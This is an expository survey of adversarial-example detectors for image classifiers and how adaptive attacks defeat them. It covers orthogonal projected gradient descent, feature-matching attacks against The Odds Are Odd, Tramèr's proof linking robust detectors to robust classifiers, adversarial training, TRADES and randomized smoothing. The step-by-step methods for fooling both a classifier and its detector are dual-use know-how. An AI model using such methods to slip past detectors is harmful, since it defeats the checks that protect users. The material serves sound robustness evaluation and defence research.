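Even with good gradients, fooling the classifier can conflict with lowering the detector's suspicion. Suppose the picture has two adjustable numbers. The step (1, 0) does most to fool the classifier, and (−0.6, 0.8) does most to lower suspicion. The second step partly undoes the first. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) remove the part of the second step that conflicts with the first. Here that leaves (0, 0.8), which lowers suspicion without affecting the classifier, at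 least for a small step. A simpler version changes the picture to fool the classifier until it gives a wrong label, then to lower suspicion until the detector accepts the picture, and switches back whenever necessary. These techniques reduced the accuracy of four published systems to 0%, and the detectors caught none of the attacks.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including those of Metzen et al. and Feinman et al. Seven of the detectors came without code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. They ran their attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and always aimed for a specific wrong label.

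Their first attacker did not know about the detector but used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is stronger than those in most of the original tests. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean pictures. Kernel density relies on attacked pictures having a lower density score than the originals, but it failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of them had a higher one.

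Another detector used principal component analysis, which breaks a picture down into patterns ordered from most to least variable across the data. On MNIST, adversarial examples contained far more of the last patterns than clean digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the pictures. MNIST digits sit in the middle, so the pixels around the edge are nearly always exactly zero, and the attacks had changed them. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

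The second attacker knew everything about the detector. For detectors that were neural networks, Carlini and Wagner added an extra label, "adversarial", to the classifier. They set the label's score to the classifier's highest score multiplied by one plus the detector's output, which is positive for suspicious inputs. If the highest score is 12, a detector output of 0.5 gives "adversarial" a score of 18, so the combined classifier chooses that label. An output of −0.5 gives it a score of 6, so the classifier's original choice stands. To make the combined classifier choose "truck", an ordinary attack therefore has to fool both the original classifier and the detector.

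This attacker defeated all ten detectors, though some required larger changes to the picture. The table gives the average ℓ2 change for five of them.

| Detector | Data | Change needed without the detector | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label learned by the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the picture | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network attached to a middle layer (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
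| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

At 3.81, people can begin to notice something wrong with a digit. On CIFAR-10, the attacked pictures still looked the same as the originals, whichever detector was attacked.

Dropout did best of the ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and it still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They found that the uncertainty score varied too sharply for the attack to follow, so they attacked many random versions of the network at once. If all the versions gave the same wrong label, their outputs would vary little and the uncertainty score would be low. This succeeded 98% of the time on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it took changes about five times larger than usual, and Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only detector of the ten that was not completely broken.

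The third attacker knew what kind of detector was in place and how its developers had trained it, but not its weights or exact training data. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Metzen and colleagues' detector on separate halves of the data and attacked the first. The resulting pictures got past the second 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes to the pictures were 28% larger.

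### Adaptive tests that were too weak

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences published at leading conferences. Several of these defences included a detector for images. The team found better attacks on all thirteen, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results.

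The Odds Are Odd detects attacks by adding noise to a picture and checking how the label scores shift. Its developers reported catching 71.4% of attacks with changes of up to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues worked out that the detector responds when noise changes the label or when the classifier is unusually confident without noise. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. One that uses all of the allowed change to raise the loss makes the classifier abnormally confident. The developers' adaptive test used an attack that survived noise but did nothing to avoid abnormal confidence.

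Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a clean picture from another class and changed the attacked picture until its label scores matched those of the clean one. The detector caught only 17% of these attacked pictures. When they also made the scores match under added noise, the detector caught none, although it still flagged some clean pictures.

The same approach defeated a detector attached to a generative classifier, which scores each label by how well it can reconstruct the input under that label. Matching the internal features of a clean picture from another class succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, an attacker could simply keep resubmitting a clean digit unchanged, because the classifier used random samples and mislabeled the same digit 5% to 10% of the time.

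*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* proposed a third detector, which combined two tests. It rejected a picture if noise changed the classifier's answer too much, which catches attacks that stop near the decision boundary. It also rejected a picture if an attack needed too many steps to change its label, which catches attacks that go too far past the boundary. The detector's developers had tested it with an attack that optimized a sum of four terms, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four at once. They also found that the developers' version of a standard attack left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient.

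Their much simpler replacement started with a high-confidence adversarial example and searched along a straight line from it back to the original picture. If a point on the line was too far from the boundary, they moved towards the original, and if it was too close, they moved away. By repeatedly halving the interval, they usually found a point that passed both tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

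These were mostly failures of method. Tramèr and colleagues used known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. The developers had often reused an attack designed for another defence, or optimised a quantity that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success.

### Training the detector against attacks on itself

If adaptive attacks defeat a detector, its developers can add them to its training data. Metzen and colleagues proposed this in the paper that introduced their detector. They compute new attacks for each small batch of training pictures, because the best attack changes as the detector learns. Each picture has a 50% chance of being attacked. They randomly choose how much weight each attack gives to avoiding detection versus fooling the classifier, so that the detector trains on the full range of attacks between those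 two goals.

This training kept the detector's accuracy above 70% at every weight tested. The attacker could change each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, and half of the test pictures were clean. A detector with 70% accuracy might catch 70% of attacks and flag 30% of clean inputs. In the earlier example of one million inputs, it would raise about 300,000 false alarms.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that training may leave fewer inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector, or make the remaining ones harder to find by following gradients. The second explanation would be worse for the defender, because an attacker could use a different search method.

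Tramèr and colleagues tested a more elaborate version of the idea, which they at first expected to withstand attack. This defense has one detector for each class, trained to reject pictures of other classes that an attacker has altered to pass as that class. Its developers' adaptive attack raised the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, although an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the label the classifier returns. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked each wrong label in turn and kept the attack that worked best. At a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% when the detectors checked an ordinary classifier. When the detectors themselves chose the label, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

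Longer attacks and more restarts lowered the result by only about one more percentage point, so the remaining 37% is probably real. This makes the result the best-supported evidence that adversarial training can help a detector. However, a classifier trained against attacks, with no option to reject inputs, has higher robust accuracy.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) report far better results in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate network to examine the image. They first trained this detector on ordinary attacks with a budget of 16/255, and it detected them perfectly on three datasets. Against the two attacks from Bryniarski and colleagues, its AUROC fell to around zero in most cases, far below chance. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attacks succeeded 84% to 99% of the time on average.

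They then trained the detector for 20 more passes through the data, using the orthogonal attack against its current version. Average success rates dropped to 2% or less, and the average AUROC rose to at least 98%. The detectors also worked well with classifiers they had not been trained with.

These results may overstate RADAR's strength. Lapid and colleagues trained it on one of the two adaptive attacks and tested it on both, but the two attacks are closely related. Each attack step could also use almost half the budget, whereas Metzen and colleagues had found that small steps were essential for fooling both the classifier and the detector.

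The clearest warning is that detection generally improved as the attack budget grew. An attacker allowed to make larger changes can still choose a smaller one, so a larger budget should never make a well-designed attack less successful. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack's success rate reached as much as 17% at some budgets, so the near-zero rates at 16/255 are probably partly due to a poor search. Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attack stopped making progress after a few steps. They took this as a sign of resilience, but it would also happen if training had only made the gradients uninformative. An attack that does not use gradients could help show which explanation is right.

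Lapid and colleagues argue that RADAR avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy because it does not modify the classifier. But at the threshold they used to measure attack success, the system rejects 5% of clean images, which robust risk with detection counts as errors. For one of their networks on CIFAR-10, adding this 5% to the 4% success rate of the orthogonal attack and the 7.6% clean error gives 16.6%. If no better attack existed, robust accuracy with detection would be at least 83%, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the best robust classifiers.

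### When a fixed attack is still informative

A fixed attack is one that researchers choose without regard to the detector. If the detector misses it, there is little point in designing an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner's first attacker used a fixed attack to expose serious problems in six of ten detectors, with much less effort than the adaptive attacks required.

Fixed attacks are also realistic in some settings. Metzen and colleagues note that a service usually has to show users the classifier's answer but can keep the detector's output private. Some attackers won't know about the detector or won't bother to study it. A detector that stops them is useful, as long as its developers don't claim it does more.

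Testing a detector on attacks that were absent from its training shows whether it has learned something more general than the traces of the attacks it trained on. In one experiment, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* trains its detector on one kind of attack and tests it on four others. This kind of test can't show what happens when an attacker deliberately avoids leaving those traces.

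Tramèr and colleagues recommend moving fixed-attack results to an appendix and concentrating on attacks designed for the specific defence. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. This also applies to earlier adaptive attacks once they become a standard test. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, follows part of this advice by using attacks on both the classifier and the detector as its final test.

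Researchers can also check the attack itself. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, 2022) slightly modify the defended network so that every input has an adversarial example. An attack that fails to find these examples is too weak to support any claim about the original network. The original tests of 11 of 13 published defences failed this check. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets still distort results. Its benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions. The rankings help researchers choose a starting attack, but the attacker's objective still has to fit the detector.

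### Signs that an evaluation is too weak

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contains a widely used checklist and warns that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item. The signs below are reasons to look more closely at a reported result.

- The paper gives only an AUROC or an accuracy, with no detection rate at a stated, low false positive rate.
- The attacker ignores the detector, or uses an adaptive attack borrowed unchanged from work on another defence.
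- A one-step attack beats one with many steps. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) found this in the original tests of a defence called Sabre, which collapsed after a correction to one line of code.
- Attacks become less successful as the budget grows.
- The detector still works at a budget that should make the task impossible. Tramèr found a detector for handwritten digits with good results at a budget larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest digit of another class.
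- The list of attacks is long, but most are small variations on the same gradient method, and none works without gradients.
- Nobody has tried random noise, or submitted the same input several times to a system that uses randomness.
- All the results are on MNIST.
- The developers have not released their code.

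## Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr offers a way to judge a detector's reported results without attacking it. Suppose one team reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and another reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Tramèr proves that the two results are equivalent, apart from the computing they require. Anyone who had the detector could build the classifier from it. Other researchers would be sceptical of the classifier, because in 2022 the best one trained without extra data reached about 79%. The detector's result deserves the same scepticism, though it sounds less surprising because a detector only has to notice an attack, not undo it.

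### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr uses "detector" for the whole system, which returns either a label or a rejection. Suppose this system mislabels or rejects a share α of clean inputs, and its robust risk with detection is β at distance ε. Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects, mislabels at most a share α of clean inputs, and has a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2.

Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have changed, the classifier works like this:

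1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return the same label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If the detector rejects all of them, return a random label.

Suppose inputs are points on a line, with a clean picture at 0 and ε = 8. The detector labels the clean picture correctly, and everywhere from −8 to 8 it either gives the correct label or rejects. An attacker moves the picture to 3, where the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within 4 of that point, from −1 to 7. It is sure to find an accepted point because the range includes the clean picture, and any accepted point has the correct label because the whole range lies between −8 and 8. If the attacker could move the picture to 6, the search would have to run from 0 to 12 to be sure of including the clean picture, and beyond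 8 the detector may accept inputs and label them wrongly.

The general proof begins with the assumption that the classifier mislabels some x̂ within ε/2 of a clean input x. This can happen in three ways.

- The detector accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. The detector then fails on an attack within its own budget.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The input x′ is therefore an attack within the budget that fools the detector.
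- The search found nothing, and the classifier guessed. Since x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, the detector must have rejected the clean input, which counts as an error.

In each case the detector fails on x at distance ε, so the classifier's robust risk at ε/2 can't be higher than the detector's at ε. Clean accuracy doesn't drop either, because the classifier repeats every label the detector gives.

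The search makes the classifier too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values. If each can change by at most four levels in either direction, there are up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, pictures to check. A gradient search would be faster but could miss inputs the detector accepts, so the proof would no longer hold.

Tramèr compares the construction to error correction in transmitted data. Suppose a sender transmits each 0 as 000 and each 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver gets an invalid message, such as 011, and can tell that an error occurred. Choosing the nearest valid message corrects the error only if noise flipped a single bit. In general, a code that can detect up to n errors can correct up to n/2, rounded down. In Tramèr's construction, clean inputs correspond to valid messages and the attacker's changes correspond to noise.

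### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier whose robust risk is β at ε/2 yields a detector whose robust risk with detection is at most β at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label. The detector therefore rejects everything close to a decision boundary, which is also the basis of a practical method.

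If the classifier gives the correct label everywhere within ε/2 of a clean input x, the search around x finds no disagreement, so the detector returns the correct label. Suppose an attacker moves x to a point x̂ up to ε away, and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label everywhere within ε/2 of x̂. But the midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier must also give it the correct label. This is a contradiction, so no such x̂ exists.

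Tramèr states this result for any distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists under the usual pixel distances. It may not exist under a distance that counts whole changes, because no word lies halfway between two words that differ by one letter. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same construction and explicitly states a similar condition, that every allowed change can be split into smaller allowed changes.

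Unlike the other construction, this one lowers clean accuracy. The new detector answers a clean input correctly only if the classifier is robust there, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of clean pictures correctly and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks at 8/255. If that 75.28% is accurate, the construction would give a detector with 75.28% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, but it would reject about 20% of the clean pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

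Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that Tramèr's measure treats the rejection of a changed input as free, however small the change. They therefore require correct answers for changes up to some fraction a of the budget and allow rejection only beyond that. For two labels, they show that rejecting everything within δε of the boundary gives an error of at most the classifier's robust risk at distance

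max{ (a + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }

With a = 0 and δ = 1/2, this is ε/2, as in Tramèr's result. If the system must answer correctly up to half the budget, the best choice is δ = 1/4, and the classifier must be robust at 3ε/4. If it must answer correctly over the whole budget, the classifier must be robust at ε, and rejection doesn't help. Chen and colleagues also prove that no better general bound exists. Rejection can therefore guarantee at most a factor of two, and this factor shrinks as the system has to answer correctly over more of the budget.

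The two tasks are also linked in practice. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector based on the classifier's margin. Adversarial training of the classifier widened its margins on clean inputs, and the unchanged detector then caught more attacks for the same number of false alarms.

### Checking published detectors

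The theorem turns any result for a detector into a result for a classifier, which researchers can compare with the best known classifiers. Tramèr borrows computer scientist Scott Aaronson's rule of thumb for spotting mistaken claims of breakthroughs in mathematics, which is to be wary when an approach seems to yield a much stronger result that the paper never mentions.

*When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017), for example, describes a detector that builds on the density score of Feinman and colleagues. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "truck", the picture's features should be too unusual for a truck and too typical of a cat, and the detector looks for both signs. Tramèr uses the detector's published error rates on CIFAR-10 to derive a robust accuracy with detection of 75% for ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75%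 robust accuracy for changes of up to 1.45, whereas the best classifier known in 2022 had 30% at that size.

The detector in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) finds an input's nearest neighbours in each layer of the network and flags the input if their classes are unusual for the label it received. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 changes of up to 4.0, the detector missed at most 19% of attacks and flagged at most 20% of clean images, and the classifier mislabelled 5%. Subtracting all three from 100% gives the implied classifier 56% robust accuracy at half that distance, 2.0. Tramèr gives 10% as the best known result. That baseline is too low, since *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) had already certified 18% at 2.0 without extra data, but 56% is still far higher.

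How the developers tested these detectors probably explains most of the gap. Miller and colleagues mostly used attacks designed without regard to the detector, and they acknowledged that an attacker with full knowledge of it would be hard to defeat. Strictly speaking, they never claimed the 75%, which Tramèr gets by treating their fixed attacks as an estimate of the worst case. Raghuram and colleagues designed an adaptive attack, but it assumed only partial knowledge of the detector and penalised larger changes instead of using all of a fixed budget.

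Tramèr surveyed 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers better than the best of 2022. The table gives six more of the 14.

| Detector | Data | Detector's budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier of 2022 at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
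| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds Are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Some of the gaps are small, and a detector that passes the check may still be worthless. *The Odds Are Odd* is one of the two detectors that passed, but Tramèr and colleagues had already found an attack it never detected.

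Classifiers have improved since 2022, so the comparison needs repeating. The Mahalanobis detector's results imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. Bunzel's best figure is 75.28% at the easier budget of 8/255, so the detector still fails the check. RADAR, the adversarially trained detector of Lapid and colleagues, also fails. Its results at 16/255 come to at least 83%, which implies a classifier with 83% robust accuracy at 8/255, about eight points above the leaderboard's best. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, so a better classifier may exist.

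Feature squeezing now passes this check, because the check becomes more lenient as classifiers improve. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, more than the 67% that feature squeezing implies. The detector itself has not improved, and stronger attacks had already bypassed it.

### Could unlimited computing explain the results?

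If a detector fails the check, either its claimed robustness is wrong or it implies a breakthrough in robust classification, and Tramèr acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show which is true. The implied classifier relies on an exhaustive search that is too slow to run in practice. If unlimited computation at inference time makes classifiers much more robust, it would be unsurprising for such a classifier to beat every practical one.

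Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018, for an artificial task with Gaussian clusters of data, that a more robust classifier needs more training examples, regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but makes errors on new ones. The constructions need no more data than the detector or classifier they start from, because they only change what happens after training.

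Later work complicates the argument about data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 66.10% by adding generated images to the training set. Even unrealistic random images helped. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.69% with a better image generator and no external datasets. Extra computation therefore replaced some of the missing data, but these methods use it before and during training, while Tramèr's classifier does its extra computation only when it receives an input.

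*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that training on generated images closed most of the gap between training and test accuracy in several certified models. Their best certified accuracy at 8/255 was still 41.78%. More data would not have helped these models much, so the training method or the models themselves must have limited their accuracy.

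There is also some evidence that computation at the time of use helps. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying one ImageNet picture can take 100,000 copies. Carlini and colleagues reached their 71%, 14 points above the previous certified record, by running each copy through a denoiser before an ordinary classifier, without retraining either model. The denoiser had learned from its own data, so the gain can't be due to computation alone. Much of the sampling also goes into proving that a label is stable, and Tramèr accepts that unlimited computation would help with proofs, since a defender could check every input within the perturbation budget.

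None of these methods comes close to an exhaustive search, so nobody knows how much one would add. But researchers have since broken many of the detectors in the survey, so weak attacks are a far more likely explanation than a hidden breakthrough.

### Does the theorem make rejection pointless?

An option to reject can raise robust accuracy considerably when the attacker's budget stays the same, so Tramèr's conclusion that it helps little, if at all, is too strong in that case. In Tramèr's own figures, the best CIFAR-10 classifier had 59% robust accuracy at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. The converse construction doubles the distance, turning this classifier into a detector with 59% robust accuracy at 20/255, where the classifier alone would reach at most 44%. Certified detectors and classifiers, whose figures do not depend on the choice of attack, also differ by about a factor of two in distance.

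Palumbo and colleagues complain that researchers have mostly used the theorem to discredit detectors, which leaves the benefits of rejection unclear. In one comparison, a small adversarially trained network had 44.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 63.4% when it could reject inputs near its decision boundary. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that a classifier with 63.4% robust accuracy exists at 4/255, well below the 79% already achieved. However, another test in the same paper gives 45.8% for an adversarially trained network with rejection, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

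They also use Tramèr's construction to build a defence that trains on the unlabelled test inputs, including any that an attacker has changed, before it answers them. In theory, adding rejection to such training lets the defence withstand changes three times as large on the same data, although the procedure may fail to find a suitable classifier. In their experiments, the defence reached 73.9% with detection at 8/255. They report that this result passes Tramèr's check because it is below a "theoretical upper bound" of 79%. But that figure is only the best result reported at 4/255, and a better classifier would raise it.

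### Patches and text

The proofs assume that the attacker's budget is measured by a true distance, which must obey the triangle inequality. An adversarial patch is a block of altered pixels that an attacker can place anywhere in a picture, and researchers usually measure it by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Two patches of 25 pixels in opposite corners do not make one patch of 50, so the triangle inequality fails. In Tramèr's construction, the attacker would add one patch and the search could add another, and a detector that withstands single patches may fail on a picture with two. Tramèr leaves this case open. The same argument does prove the weaker result that a detector that withstands any two patches yields a classifier that withstands any one.

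For text, the number of letters inserted, deleted or replaced is a true distance, so a robust detector still yields a robust classifier. This result does not carry over to a budget based on meaning, because several rewordings can each leave a sentence's meaning almost unchanged but together change it completely. The theorem also does not apply when an attacker may type anything, because there is then no bound ε to halve.

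### Which limits on classifiers also apply to detectors

Some proofs limit how robust any classifier can be, however much computing it uses, and these limits carry over to detectors at twice the distance. For example, Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy has a robust risk of at least some β at distance ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then have a robust risk with detection of at least β at 2ε, because otherwise the construction would turn it into a classifier that beats the limit. Tramèr's paper gives this distance as ε/2, but the theorem supports 2ε.

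The same reasoning applies to the extra training data that robustness requires, and to the trade-off between withstanding different kinds of change, such as many tiny alterations and a few large ones.

Computational limits on robust classifiers do not carry over to detectors. Researchers have used cryptography to design artificial tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient method can learn it. An efficient detector for such a task would imply only a slow classifier, so it would not contradict these results. Tramèr considers an efficient version of the construction implausible, at least with this kind of search. Cryptographers have separately studied when an equivalence still holds if computation is limited.

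## Hardening the model against what the detector misses

Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks, and the model behind it answers correctly on 60% of attacked inputs. If the two fail independently, 10% × 40% = 4% of attacks succeed. If every attack the detector misses also fools the model, the full 10% succeed. The two rates alone aren't enough to determine the actual figure, so a test has to count the attacks that get past both.

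Neither figure limits the success of an attacker who optimises against both the detector and the model. The 10% covers only the attacks the defender tried, and adaptive attacks have made several published detectors miss everything. When the detector misses everything, the attacker succeeds on every input for which some change within the budget fools the model, which is 40% of inputs if the model's true robust accuracy is 60%. Hardening the model lowers this percentage, which is the most the attacker can achieve even if the detector fails completely.

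### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their model on one-step attacks. Madry and colleagues later gave adversarial training the form that most researchers now use, which *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review combined with a testing tool, describes as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of J(θ, x̂, y) ]

E is the average over the training examples. The inner part looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss J most for the current weights θ. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. Developers can't solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD:

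1. Start at a random point within ε of the training picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, often ten times in all.

A pixel might have brightness 100 out of 255, with a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 2. The random start puts it at 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which step 4 reduces to 108. If changes to other pixels later reverse the gradient, the pixel moves back down to 106.

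The developer then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, and computes new attacks for the next batch because the old ones were made for the previous weights. Some developers also train the model to reject inputs. Developers of language models similarly train on adversarial prompts.

The inner search may miss the worst change to the input. Training may then only make the gradients uninformative, which researchers call gradient masking. This may have happened with RADAR.

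Longer training can also make the model less robust on new pictures. In an experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a network trained with ten-step PGD suddenly became more robust on test pictures after 100 passes through the data, when the training schedule reduced the size of the weight updates. Its robust accuracy then fell as training continued. A developer can limit this loss by keeping a copy of the network from near the peak.

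### Choosing between clean and robust accuracy

TRADES, a 2019 method, splits the objective into two terms, so the developer can choose how much each one counts:

J(θ, x, y) + β · max over x̂ of D( g(x), g(x̂) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. In the second, g(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the labels, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much an attack changes them. A larger β puts more weight on stability.

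Suppose there are two labels. Model A gives the correct label a probability of 95% on a clean picture and 70% under attack. Model B gives it 75% on the clean picture and 72% under attack. With β = 1, A has the lower total, 0.25 against 0.29. With β = 6, A's total rises to 1.25 and B's only to 0.30. Training with the higher β therefore favours B, which is much less confident on the clean picture and only slightly better under attack.

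TRADES is also vulnerable to gradient masking. *Auto-ART* cites later work that found gradient masking under certain settings, so a developer who changes β or the training attack needs to test the resulting model with other attacks.

### How robust the best models are

Most researchers now test hardened models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and one uses no gradients. When its developers re-tested more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was often more than ten percentage points below the published figure. In a smaller example from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who maintain the leaderboard *RobustBench*, a simple PGD attack left one hardened model with 58% accuracy on 50 pictures, and two of AutoAttack's four attacks reduced it to 52%.

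The table gives results from the leaderboard's model tables, in which the newest entries date from 2024.

| Data and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Best model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
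| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Best model | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Robustness has improved a lot since TRADES, but an attacker can still change even the best model's answer from correct to wrong on one in five CIFAR-10 pictures. The best ImageNet model is also more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on clean pictures, but it is a larger and newer type of network. When both models were ResNet-50s, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points.

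Bunzel gives 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model, which is its score under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues rank the same model second, at 73.10%. They also accept results from attacks designed for a particular model, so their lower figure probably comes from a stronger attack.

The RobustBench leaderboard accepts only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while answering. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. They make an exception for defences with a proof of robustness, such as randomized smoothing.

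### Randomized smoothing

The noise in randomized smoothing is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the winning label among the noisy copies stays the same under every ℓ2 change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A defender who knows only p_A can assume all the other copies get the runner-up label, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

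For example, if σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies get the label "ship", the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attacker who shifts the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a shift of length r lowers the 1.28 by r/σ. A shift of 0.5 therefore lowers it to 0.28, so 61% of the copies still get the label "ship". A shift of 0.64 lowers it to 0, which ties the vote.

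The defender has to estimate p_A from a sample and use a lower bound. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. A larger σ extends the radius but hides more of the image, so the classifier makes more mistakes.

The guarantee is for ℓ2 distance and becomes much weaker when converted to a per-pixel limit. If all 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 picture change by 8/255, the ℓ2 change is 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of only about 3/255 to every value. Other proofs use a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the model's scores can change.

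### Cleaning and correcting inputs

Purification tries to remove the attacker's change before the picture reaches the classifier. One version adds noise to drown out the change and then uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, to reconstruct a natural-looking picture. Purification doesn't require retraining the classifier, but reconstruction takes computation and can remove details the classifier needs, including from clean pictures if the purifier runs on every input.

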